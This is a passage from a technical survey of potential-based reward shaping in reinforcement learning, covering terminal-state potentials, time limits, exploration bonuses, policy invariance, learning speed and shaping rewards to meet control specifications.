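Adding the base reward a second time also never changes the best policy, because it doubles every reward. But the added term, which is 1 for arriving at the goal, is not potential-based. If the base reward instead subtracted 0.5 for arriving there, adding the same term would make the agent seek a goal it should avoid.

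Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show where such counterexamples come from. The discounted sum of a potential-based term over an endless route depends only on where the route starts. They prove that any bounded term with this property is potential-based. So a bounded term that is not potential-based has different sums on at least two endless routes from the same state. If the sums differ by 2, one can construct a task in which the agent chooses between these routes and earns 1 more in discounted base reward on the route with the lower sum. After shaping, the other route is better by 1.

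The original converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so even a jump from one end of the corridor to the other might be possible. Designers usually know more. Jenner and colleagues prove that the converse still holds when the designer knows that some moves are impossible, as long as different actions could lead to different next states. For example, if the designer knows that a robot moves on a grid but not where the walls are, potential-based terms are still the only ones that are safe for every base reward and every arrangement of walls.

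The same paper shows how to recognise a term that is not potential-based by comparing two routes of two moves each, with the same start and end states. From cell 4, an agent can reach cell 5 by staying and then going right, or go right and then stay there. With an ordinary bonus of 1 for each arrival in cell 5, the routes give discounted totals of 0.99 and 1.99. These differ, so the bonus is not potential-based. With the potential of 10, the totals are equal, at 0.99 × 9.9 = 9.801 and 9.9 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 9.801.

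If all such pairs agree, the term is potential-based, provided that any two moves from the same state can each be followed by one more move to a common state. The corridor meets this condition in the middle but not at the ends, because an agent that has fallen into the pit cannot reach the same state as one that has not. The ends of episodes therefore need a separate rule.

### Terminal states need a potential of zero

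The proof treats the end of an episode as an absorbing state. If that state has potential Φ, the agent should keep receiving γΦ − Φ at every later step. Training programs stop when the episode ends, so the agent never receives these rewards.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the consequence. Over an episode of N moves, from s₀ to s_N, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, which leaves

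shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions do not affect the last term, but they can affect where and when the episode ends, so γᴺΦ(s_N) can change the best policy.

In Grześ's counterexample, an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two actions that both end the episode. One gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with potential 1,000. The other gives a reward of 100 and leads to a state with potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the action with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9.

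The remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. The final move then subtracts the whole potential of the state before it, which cancels the potential added on entering that state. Suppose the potential of each cell from 1 to 9 is its number, and the base reward for reaching the goal is 1. Moving from cell 9 to the goal then gives 1 − 9 = −8, so the agent receives a large negative reward for succeeding. Staying in cell 9 is still worse, because it subtracts 0.09 at every step, for a discounted total of 9 if the agent stays forever. Finishing is better by 1, the base reward for the goal.

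Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping term on the final move. The 2017 paper explains that this only moves the problem back by one state. If cell 1 has a potential of 10, an agent could collect 9.9 on entering it and then fall into the pit with no offsetting deduction.

Giving all terminal states the same non-zero potential is also unsafe in general. It works without discounting if every episode eventually ends, because every route then gains the same amount. This is why the leftover total of 9 in Klassen's undiscounted example did not change the best policy. With discounting, a positive potential favours ending the episode early. Suppose the pit and the goal both have a potential of 20 and all other cells have 0. From cell 1, falling into the pit at once returns 19.8, while walking to the goal returns 0.92 + 18.27 = 19.19.

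Non-zero terminal potentials can also mislead several agents that learn together. Grześ describes a game in which two agents jointly reach endings worth 10, 9 or −10. The agents would not normally settle on the −10 ending, because one of them could do better by changing its first move. A large enough potential at that ending removes this incentive, so the agents can settle there.

### Time limits

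Grześ also sets the potential to zero in any state where an episode stops, even if a time limit cut the episode off. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Müller and Kudenko also recommend a potential of zero at truncation. Using zero there is correct if the learner counts rewards only up to the cut-off.

However, many learners keep the estimated value of the next state after a truncation, as the first section explained. That estimate comes from shaped rewards, so it is already lower by Φ(s′). The usual shaping term then gives the right target:

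R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × (V(s′) − Φ(s′)) = R + γV(s′) − Φ(s).

If the program sets the potential to zero when the time limit stops an episode, it subtracts γΦ(s′) from the target without having added it. The table shows the effect when this happens as an agent moves from cell 4 to cell 5, which has a potential of 10.

| Treatment of the time limit | Value used for cell 5 | Correct potential for cell 5 | Correct target | Target with the wrong potential |
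|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner estimates the value beyond the cut-off | −9.04 | 10 | 0.95 | −8.95 |
| Learner counts nothing beyond the cut-off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |

The error in the first row makes cell 5 look much worse than it is every time an episode times out there. The error in the second row gives the agent an incentive to get to cell 5 quickly, before time runs out.

*Reward Shaping* proves that, in a process of fixed length, the designer must subtract the final state's potential from any final payoff. This rule covers both cases. When the learner estimates the value beyond the cut-off, that estimate acts as the final payoff and already includes the subtraction. When the learner counts nothing beyond the cut-off, the final payoff is 0, and subtracting the potential is equivalent to setting the final state's potential to zero in the shaping term.

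### Potentials that change over time

A designer may want to change the potential during training, for example because the program is learning it. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to the form

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent is in s and s′. The important detail is that the program must subtract the same number when the agent leaves a state as it used when the agent arrived.

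Suppose an agent enters cell 5 when its potential is 10 and receives 9.9. The program then raises the potential to 20, and the agent leaves on the next step. If the program subtracts the old potential of 10, the discounted total is zero. If it looks up the new potential and subtracts 20, the total is -9.9. If the potential had fallen to 5, the same mistake would make the total 4.95, so an agent could learn to seek out states whose potential is about to fall.

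A designer can also reduce a potential to zero during training without changing the best policy, provided the added reward correctly accounts for the changing potential. An ordinary bonus reduced in the same way can mislead the agent until the bonus becomes small enough.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a fixed potential has the same effect on learning as a different set of initial Q-values. Devlin and Kudenko showed that this equivalence does not extend to potentials that change over time. They also proved that such potentials preserve the Nash equilibria when several agents learn together. Nash equilibria are the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

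### Potentials that depend on the action

Sometimes a designer knows which action is good in a state, rather than which states are good. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed a potential Φ(s, a) for each pair of state and action. The shaping term becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The steps of the earlier proof now give shaped Q-values of Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because the subtracted amount differs between actions, the action with the highest shaped Q-value may not be the best one. As Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, explain, the guarantee holds only if the learner adds Φ(s, a) back to the Q-values.

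Without this correction, the advice can discourage the action it was meant to encourage. Suppose a designer gives a potential of 1 to going right from cell 5 and 0 to everything else. The shaped Q-values in cell 5 are −0.039 for right, 0.951 for staying and 0.941 for left. An agent that picks the highest of these stays, then faces the same choice at the next step and stays again. Staying forever returns 0, which is still more than the −0.039 for going right, so the agent never leaves. If it adds the potentials back before choosing, the value for right rises to 0.961, which is the highest of the three, and the agent goes right.

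To use this method, a designer therefore has to change the program's rule for choosing actions as well as the reward function. The reward also depends on the next action, which many training programs do not allow for. A second version of the method uses the previous action instead.

Forbes and colleagues also describe a later attempt to combine action-dependent and time-dependent potentials, which would have let a designer automatically convert an ordinary reward function into potential-based form. Other researchers then proved that this method preserves the best choice only for the first action of a trajectory, and later actions may be suboptimal. They proposed instead reducing the weight of the added reward to zero during training. This preserves the best policy, but only because the added reward eventually disappears, so the designer has to balance its benefits against its risks.

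### Bonuses for exploration

Many programs add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, a technique called intrinsic motivation. Some count how often the agent has visited each state, and others measure how badly a neural network predicts what happens next. These bonuses can change the best policy. In one well-known case, an agent that received reward for unpredictable observations became stuck watching a screen of random images.

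An ordinary potential cannot represent such bonuses because they depend on the agent's history as well as its current state. Forbes and colleagues found a more general condition. For a potential Φ_t that may depend on anything in the agent's history, the optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of

γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t

does not depend on the action that the agent takes at time t, where N is the time at which the episode ends. Setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ did, is one way to meet this condition when Φ_t does not depend on that action. Another is to let both terms depend on the action in such a way that the effects cancel.

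Their first method, PBIM, gives the exploration bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual until the last step of the episode. It replaces the bonus on that step with

−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ).

The division by powers of γ makes up for the delay, so the discounted bonuses and deductions add up to zero. From any point in the episode, the deductions for past bonuses also have the same discounted value however long the episode lasts, so the agent cannot reduce that value by ending the episode earlier or later.

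Unlike *ELLA*, PBIM subtracts the bonuses even when an episode fails. Forbes and colleagues argue that the bonuses still guide the agent, because the long delay before the subtraction makes it hard for the agent to learn that they add nothing to the return.

Delaying the deduction to the end makes it very large in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of about 1.09 at the end of a 10-step episode, but about 23,000 at the end of a 1,000-step episode. A penalty that large could cause the neural network problems described in the previous section.

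A generalised method, GRM, lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus. The program must subtract every bonus exactly once in total, and never before the agent has received it. For example, it could subtract each bonus ten steps later, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. The deduction for a bonus of 1 would then be at most 1.11, but the agent might learn sooner that the bonuses cancel. If the program subtracts each bonus immediately, the agent gets no guidance. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM can reproduce every potential-based shaping term that preserves the optimal policies.

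If the bonuses are always positive, PBIM's large final deduction may at first teach the agent that states near the end of an episode are bad, even though these are often the states it should explore. A variant of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that the expected added reward is zero throughout the episode.

Both methods require a bonus that does not depend on the agent's later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition, but "empowerment" bonuses, which measure how much influence the agent's future actions can have, generally do not. Forbes and colleagues report that both methods kept agents from settling on suboptimal policies and could speed up training in two small grid tasks, DoorKey and Cliff Walking.

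*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), by the same group, removes a restriction that PBIM and GRM share. Both require the expected return from the added rewards to be the same whichever action the agent takes, which is stricter than necessary. In cell 5 of the corridor, going right is better than staying by 0.0096, so the designer could add 0.005 to the value of staying, or any positive amount to the value of going right, without changing the best action. The new method, ADOPS, allows such differences. The paper reports better results than earlier optimality-preserving methods and the unmodified exploration bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare.

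### All the changes that preserve the best policy

ADOPS shows that, for a given task, potential-based terms are only some of the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) set out to characterise all such changes when the dynamics are fixed.

The Bellman equation gives a test for such a change. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if there is some function V′ for which

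E[R′ + γV′(s′)] = V′(s)

for every action that was optimal before, while the left-hand side is smaller than V′(s) for every other action. The function V′ is then the optimal value function for the new reward. With potential-based shaping, V′ is V\* − Φ.

The test allows rewards that are very different from the original. In the corridor, a reward of 0 for choosing "right" and −1 for any other action passes with V′ = 0 everywhere. But the designer must already know the best policy to write this reward, and it stops working if the dynamics change. If somebody connects the motor backwards, so that "right" moves the agent left, the best policy under this reward leads into the pit. Under the base reward and its potential-based versions, the best policy still leads to the goal.

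The table lists several kinds of harmless change, from those that need little knowledge of the task to those that need the most.

| Change to the reward | What stays the same | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number | Optimal policies and the ranking of all policies | Nothing |
| Potential-based shaping | Optimal policies, the ranking of all policies and the margins between actions | How episodes end and how the learner treats the ending |
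| Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average | All Q-values | The probabilities of the outcomes |
| Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | Optimal policies | Which actions are best |

The third row applies when the outcome of an action is partly random. Suppose a move succeeds 80% of the time and gives a reward of 1 whether it succeeds or not. The designer could instead give 1.25 for success and nothing for failure, and the average reward would still be 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the move succeeds only 50% of the time on the real machine, the average falls to 0.625, and the best policy may change.

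Grześ notes that a shaping term that is not potential-based still leaves the best policy unchanged if its average is the same for every state and action, but the designer has to tune it to the specific transition probabilities. In an episodic task, the average must also be zero, because a constant reward at every step can change the best time to finish.

Skalse and colleagues study these changes because some programs infer a reward function from examples of good behaviour. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour, no amount of such data can determine which one is correct. This ambiguity matters for some uses of the reward, but if the program only needs an optimal policy for the same environment, any reward that passes the test is good enough.

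The rows of the table also differ for learners that deliberately keep their choices partly random. Skalse and colleagues describe a policy that chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × A), where A is the action's Q-value minus the highest Q-value in that state. With β = 100, this policy goes right from cell 5 about 65% of the time. Potential-based shaping does not change A, so this probability stays the same. Doubling every reward doubles A and raises the probability to about 86%, even though the optimal policy is the same.

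## How shaping changes the speed of learning

An agent can need very different amounts of training under two reward functions that have the same optimal policy. The invariance theorem in the previous section concerns only the optimal policy. Learning speed depends largely on the first rewards the agent receives, because they determine which actions it tries again and therefore which states it sees.

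### What the first updates decide

Q-learning corrects one estimate after every move:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the update removes. Suppose every estimate starts at the same number, Q₀. Müller and Kudenko point out that the first update then raises the estimate if R is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it if R is smaller. Most learners usually take the action with the highest estimate, so they repeat actions whose estimates have risen and avoid those whose estimates have fallen.

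Suppose the agent in the corridor receives the base reward, starts in cell 1 with all estimates at zero, and picks at random when estimates are equal. Every move except the one into the goal gives 0, so the estimates stay at zero and the agent moves at random until it first reaches the goal. That first success changes only the estimate for going right from cell 9. The next success changes the estimate in cell 8, and so on. The changes take 54 episodes on average to reach cell 1. Grześ and Kudenko identify this slow backward spread as the problem shaping is meant to relieve.

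With a potential of one tenth of the cell number, and zero in the pit and at the goal, going right from cell 1 gives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.098, staying gives −0.001, and falling into the pit gives −0.1. The signs are correct in every other cell too, so the agent needs to try "right" only once in each. It can fall into the pit at most once, and it reaches the goal by its second episode.

The scale of the potential affects how fast the agent learns. With the potential from the previous section, which equals the cell number, the move into the goal gives a shaped reward of −8. If α is 0.1, one success lowers the estimate for finishing to −0.8, while staying in cell 9 once lowers the estimate for staying only to −0.009. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the agent spends a long time next to the goal before it tries to finish again. For a goal reward of 1, other rewards of 0 and estimates that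 start at zero, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require the potential to lie between 0 and 1.

### Shaping as a set of starting values

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect on Q-learning as changing its starting estimates. The proof compares two learners that go through the same sequence of moves. One starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the base reward plus the shaping term, while the other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the base reward.

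Suppose that both have changed their estimates by the same amounts so far, which is true at the start because neither has changed anything. Write Q for the shaped learner's present estimates, so that the other learner's are Q + Φ. The error for the shaped learner's next update is

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The other learner's error is

R + γ × max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

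Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can be taken out of the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both learners therefore make the same change again, and by induction they always will. Their estimates in any state differ by Φ(s) for every action, so they make the same choices under any rule that depends only on the differences between action estimates, as all the usual rules do. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to SARSA and related algorithms.

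For example, with α = 0.1 and the potential equal to the cell number, a shaped learner whose estimates start at zero has an error of 0.99 × 5 − 4 = 0.95 when it moves from cell 4 to cell 5, and it raises its estimate for cell 4 to 0.095. An unshaped learner whose estimates start at 4 in cell 4 and 5 in cell 5 has the same error and raises its estimate for cell 4 to 4.095.

When the estimates are stored in a table, Wiewiora therefore recommends setting their starting values directly instead of changing the reward. The equivalence also explains how a potential can slow learning. In a deterministic task, the time the agent needs to find the goal grows polynomially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are above the true ones, but can grow exponentially if they are too low.

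With a neural network, a designer cannot write a chosen number into each state, and Wiewiora left the case of continuous states open. If the program calculates every Q-value as the network's output plus Φ(s), the argument above still holds, because the errors and the updates to the network stay the same. The argument does not carry over to training the network beforehand to output Φ, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and a state's starting value may be lost before the agent first visits it.

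The first experiments with potentials used small tables. Klassen describes the grid worlds of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in which the agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite one. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting, and a move goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8 to account for the random moves. On a 10 × 10 grid, this gives −22.5 at the start. The experiments also used half of this potential.

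A harder version had four numbered flags that the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. Its potential was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly and n is the number of flags collected so far. The agent's state included n, as the potential requires. These potentials greatly sped up training, according to Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, but in each case the designer already knew roughly how far every state was from the goal.

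### How far ahead the agent has to look

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difficulty of a reward by its reward horizon, the number of steps the agent has to look ahead to tell which action is best now. The definition also requires the difference in average return between actions to be large enough, compared with the noise, for the agent to detect it in a reasonable number of trials.

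Under the base reward, the agent in cell 1 has to look nine steps ahead to see any benefit from going right. With three actions, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences of that length. If the potential is one tenth of the cell number, the agent only has to look one step ahead and compare three actions. Looking one step ahead is also enough in any task if the potential is V\*, because the average shaped reward is 0 for an optimal action and negative for every other action.

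Laud and DeJong built a simple algorithm around this idea. It tests every short policy from a state until it knows the best first action, then moves on to the states that action leads to. Its training time grows exponentially with the reward horizon, but depends on the size of the critical region, the states an optimal policy is likely to visit, rather than on the total number of states.

Another experiment used ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, with about 30 actions per episode and ten training runs for each setting. The program gave the shaping reward after every action, or its average after every five or fifteen actions.

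| Shaping reward | Episodes until the average distance reached 11 m |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The order agrees with the theory, but the program gave an average instead of a sum, so the agent with a five-action interval also received only about a fifth as much shaping reward in total. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the size of the reward.

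### Ruling out parts of the state space

Laud and DeJong's theory requires a known reward horizon. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) instead studied how much a rough estimate of the optimal values can speed up learning. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ and a factor β such that the true value of every state is at most β × Ṽ.

The algorithm uses the estimate Ṽ in two ways. First, it scales the exploration bonus by Ṽ, so the agent spends less effort on states that cannot be worth much. As in many theoretical methods, the bonus is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried an action. Second, the algorithm caps its own estimate of a state's value at β × Ṽ. If Ṽ is 0.2 and β is 2, the cap is 0.4, so an agent that already has a route worth 0.7 need not explore that state.

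In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal at one end. Without guidance, it has to explore nearly the whole maze, but a good estimate lets it ignore the half that leads away from the goal.

The result concerns regret, the total return the agent loses over T episodes by not following the best policy from the beginning. In simplified form, the regret is at most of the order of

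B × log(T/δ) + (the usual regret bound, counting only the states that Ṽ did not rule out).

B depends on the task and the quality of the estimate, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The usual bound grows with the square root of T. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 episodes, the square root of T grows tenfold while log T grows by only half, so the number of states left in the second term matters most in long training.

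The exploration bonus fades as the agent gains experience, so it does not distort the final policy. The guarantee requires β to be large enough, because a ceiling that is too low could rule out the best route. Gupta and colleagues describe a way to find β during training. Their theorem applies to this algorithm, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite number of states, and does not predict how much a shaping term will help a neural network.

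### A perfect potential that fails

Using V\* as the potential reduces the reward horizon to one, but the speed of learning still depends on the initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25 × 25 grid, where the agent had to go from one corner to the opposite one and received a reward only at the goal. When all estimates started at −1 or at 1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at zero, it converged quickly but took much longer to become stable. A slightly negative start removed this delay. The paper prints that value as 0.01, but its argument requires a number below zero, so a minus sign is probably missing.

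In the corridor with Φ = V\*, for example, the shaped rewards in cell 5 are 0 for going right, −0.0096 for staying and −0.0191 for going left. If the estimates start at −1, the threshold (1 − γ)Q₀ is −0.01. The reward for staying is slightly above this threshold, so the estimate for staying rises and the agent stays again. That estimate climbs towards −0.96, while the first target for going right is only 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99. The agent then prefers to stay until better estimates have spread back from the goal.

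If the estimates start at 1, the threshold is 0.01, and even the best action falls short. The agent has to try every action many times. With α = 0.1, the first update lowers the estimate for going right by only 0.1%, although its correct value is 0. If the estimates start at −0.01, the threshold is −0.0001. Going right is then the only action whose estimate rises, so one try is enough.

A larger grid or a lower discount factor can make the problem worse. Müller and Kudenko used γ = 0.95 for their other grid experiments. At that discount factor, a starting value of −1 raises the estimate even for a step directly away from the goal if the agent is more than 14 moves from it.

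### Shifting the potential

Changing the starting estimates would solve this, but it is hard to do in a neural network. Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential instead:

shifted Φ(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1).

This adds b to the reward for every move that does not end the episode. If r is the base reward for an ordinary step, the right choice is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

The shaped reward then exceeds the threshold exactly when γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is positive, whatever r and Q₀ are.

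Terminal states keep a potential of zero, so the last move gets an extra b/(1 − γ) instead of b, as with the constant shifts in the fourth section. The table shows the result for γ = 0.95.

| Reward per step | Starting estimate | b | Added to the potential | Extra reward on ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.05 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −20 | +20 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | +20 | −20 |

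With a reward of −1 per step, ending an episode gives an extra 20, whether the episode succeeds or fails. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but a learner that has found only a bad ending gets a large reward there and keeps going back.

In the grid experiments, when only the goal gave a reward, the agents converged within 250,000 steps only if b had the value matching the starting estimate (−1, 0 or 1). When each step gave −1, again only the matching b worked, but some of the five runs converged very quickly and others not at all. The program also set the potential to zero when the 250-step limit stopped an episode, and the unsuccessful runs kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out. Keeping both the usual potential and the estimated value of the next state at a time-out should prevent this.

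#### Small improvements

A positive potential can also produce a shaping reward with the wrong sign when the agent improves only slightly. The shaping reward is negative if the potential increases by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. On the 25 × 25 grid, a potential that rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal increases by 1/48 per move. At γ = 0.95, the agent would get negative shaping rewards for moving towards the goal once it had completed more than 19 of the 48 moves.

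Müller and Kudenko therefore use 32 raised to the power of the original potential. One move toward the goal then multiplies the potential by 32^(1/48) ≈ 1.075, which more than makes up for the 5% lost to discounting, so the shaping reward has the right sign at any distance from the goal.

#### Cart Pole and Mountain Car

They repeated the test on two standard control problems with DQN, the neural-network learner from the fourth section, and ran each setting ten times with γ = 0.99. In Cart Pole, each step gives +1 until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. The potential was higher when the pole was closer to upright. Shaped agents learned a better policy faster than unshaped ones when b was zero or below, but their scores stayed close to zero when b was above zero.

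The extra reward when an episode ends probably explains the difference. At γ = 0.99 it is 100b, so dropping the pole would add 100 to the reward if b = 1 and subtract 100 if b = −1.

In Mountain Car, the agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until the car reaches the top of the hill, and each episode is limited to 200 steps. The potential was the car's speed, an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down whenever it changes direction. Agents reliably solved the task only with b = 0 and b = 1. The best policies came from b = 1, the value that the formula gives when Q₀ is near zero. Müller and Kudenko report these results only as learning curves, without final scores.

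### Using the learner's own estimates

All these potentials require the designer to know something about the task. Adamczyk and colleagues instead use the learner's current estimate of the state's value, multiplied by a number η, as the potential. The designer only has to tune η, and the change takes one line of code in many existing programs.

The potential changes with every update, so convergence required a proof. For a table of estimates, learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The values then settle at V\*/(1 + η), and the differences between the values of the actions in each state are the same as without shaping. At γ = 0.99, however, the upper limit on η is only about 0.005.

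On 40 Atari games, they tested values of η from 0.5 to 10, roughly 100 to 2,000 times the limit, with five training runs of 10 million steps per setting. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of the human level, and the best overall value of η was about 2. When they chose the best η for each game separately, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but fell in six.

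Picking the best of six settings, each run five times, would produce some apparent gains by chance. The method may also work partly by changing the learning rate. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, for a simple learner of state values, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number, so η = 2 triples the learning rate. All the Atari runs used the same nominal learning rate, so they do not show what raising it alone would have achieved.

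In a 7 × 7 grid with γ = 0.8, the best η was about three times the proven limit and reduced the number of updates by roughly 20%. The method also improved learning on a simulated pendulum with continuous actions, tested with 20 runs for each η. Negative values of η made learning worse in every test with neural networks, although the theorem allows them.

### A humanoid robot

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared potentials with ordinary bonuses on a much larger control problem. A simulated humanoid was trained to run at a commanded speed and turning rate, using ten leg joints. The base reward was for following these commands, with penalties for jerky movement, high torque and falling. The shaping terms rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. One version gave these terms as bonuses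 at every step, and the other used them as potentials.

Potentials gave slightly faster learning and a slightly higher final base return. The variance between runs was 0.95 with potentials, 1.91 with ordinary bonuses and 2.03 without shaping, but each version had only ten training runs, so a twofold difference in variance could be chance.

Jeon and colleagues found a clearer difference when they multiplied the weight of each shaping term by factors from 0.1 to 10. The base return changed little with potentials, but large weights on ordinary bonuses made the robot satisfy the bonus at the expense of running. The bonus for an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body has to lean and sway.

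These potentials were not strictly policy-invariant, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term to make training much faster and more stable. As the previous section explained, this leaves a small ordinary bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′). At γ = 0.99 and the tuned weights, this bonus is between 100 and 500 times smaller than the ordinary bonuses they tested. It would still be small after a tenfold increase, which is consistent with the robot's tolerance of different weights.

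Jeon and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment that used a value function learned in simulation as its potential. This let a cart-and-pole controller learn directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero, maximizing only the immediate reward. The learner needed a higher discount factor when the value function was too inaccurate, and the reward horizon predicts both results.

### When an ordinary bonus learns faster

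Omitting the discount factor from the shaping term in the humanoid experiment is an example of giving up exact invariance to speed up learning. The robot updates its movements 100 times a second, so its posture changes little between steps. Near an upright posture, where the potential is about 1, a correct shaping term with γ = 0.99 gives a negative reward for any improvement in potential smaller than about 0.01. Without the discount factor, every improvement gives a positive reward.

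An agent can also learn to hold a state faster with an ordinary bonus than with a potential. A potential of 10 for an upright pendulum subtracts 0.1 for each step it stays upright. If the estimates start at zero, the first updates lower the estimate for balancing, and the agent tries other actions. A bonus of 1 per step raises that estimate at once. The bonus does little harm if staying upright is the whole task.

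When the bonus is only a hint, the faster signal from ordinary bonuses lowers the base return. The humanoid learned to satisfy its ordinary bonuses very quickly and ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the suggested 0.6. With potential-based shaping, it ran at 0.639 metres and obtained a higher base return. The agents with ordinary bonuses ended with a slightly lower base return than agents with no shaping. The unshaped agents' legs turned inwards, and both kinds of shaping corrected this fault.

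Even a bonus too small to change the optimal policy can slow learning. A bonus of 0.005 for each arrival in cell 5 is below the threshold of 0.0096 from the second section, so the optimal policy is still to leave the cell. But an agent that has not found the goal has experienced a return of up to 0.5 from staying and nothing from leaving. It has to reach the goal through random moves before it can learn that going there gives a return of 0.961.

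An ordinary bonus is not always faster either. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for every step right gives about the same first signal as a potential of one tenth of the cell number, so the designer gains almost no speed. The bonus also makes the right policy no longer the best one, because stepping right and left forever returns 5.0, while walking from cell 1 to the goal returns 1.8.

Gupta and colleagues observe that unbiased potential-based shaping is nevertheless rare in practice, and most applications use carefully tuned rewards that may be biased. Some recent robot work has begun to reward differences between successive states for other reasons. In *Into My Arms*, for example, a per-step bonus had made the robot rush. Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential form whenever a reward depends only on the state, because the conversion is simple and reduces the time spent tuning weights.

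## Choosing bonuses and penalties to meet a control specification

Control engineers usually state their requirements in numbers, for example that a pendulum must be within a few degrees of upright after ten seconds and stay there. A base reward such as minus the squared angle contains no deadline, so its optimal policy may bring the pendulum upright too late. Potential-based shaping cannot correct this, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The designer has to add bonuses and penalties and choose their sizes so that the new optimal policy meets the requirement.

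### A bonus for staying and a penalty for leaving

*Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues, 2023) gives a procedure for choosing the sizes of the bonuses and penalties. The specification requires the system to enter a goal region around the target state by a settling time S, then stay there until time N. Both times count from the start, so with N = 1,000, a system that enters on step 400 must stay for another 600 steps. The region can also move, for example when a robot has to follow a path.

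The designer chooses a return threshold σ, adds a bonus b for every move that ends inside the region, and subtracts a penalty p for every move that leaves it. If b, p and σ satisfy the first four conditions below, every trajectory with a return above σ meets the specification. The fifth condition ensures that such returns are possible in principle. U_out and U_in are the largest base rewards for moves that end outside and inside the region, respectively, and L_in is the smallest base reward for a move that ends inside.

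| Condition in words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Any step inside gives at least as much as any step outside | L_in + b ≥ U_out |
| A trajectory that never enters cannot exceed σ | U_out/(1 − γ) ≤ σ |
| A trajectory that enters after step S cannot exceed σ | [U_out × (1 − γ^S) + (U_in + b) × γ^S]/(1 − γ) ≤ σ |
| A trajectory that leaves by step N cannot exceed σ | (U_in + b) × [1/(1 − γ) − γ^(N−1)] + γ^(N−1) × (U_out − p) ≤ σ |
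| A trajectory that is always inside does exceed σ | (L_in + b)/(1 − γ) > σ |

A trajectory can break the specification in three ways, and the proof finds the highest possible return for each:

- It never enters the region. Each step then gives at most U_out.
- It enters too late. The best such trajectory enters on step S + 1 and stays, because steps inside give at least as much as steps outside.
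- It leaves too early. The best such trajectory is inside from the first step, leaves on step N, when discounting has shrunk the penalty the most, and returns on the next step.

The second, third and fourth conditions keep these returns at or below σ. If some policy has a return above σ, the optimal policy does too, so it meets the specification.

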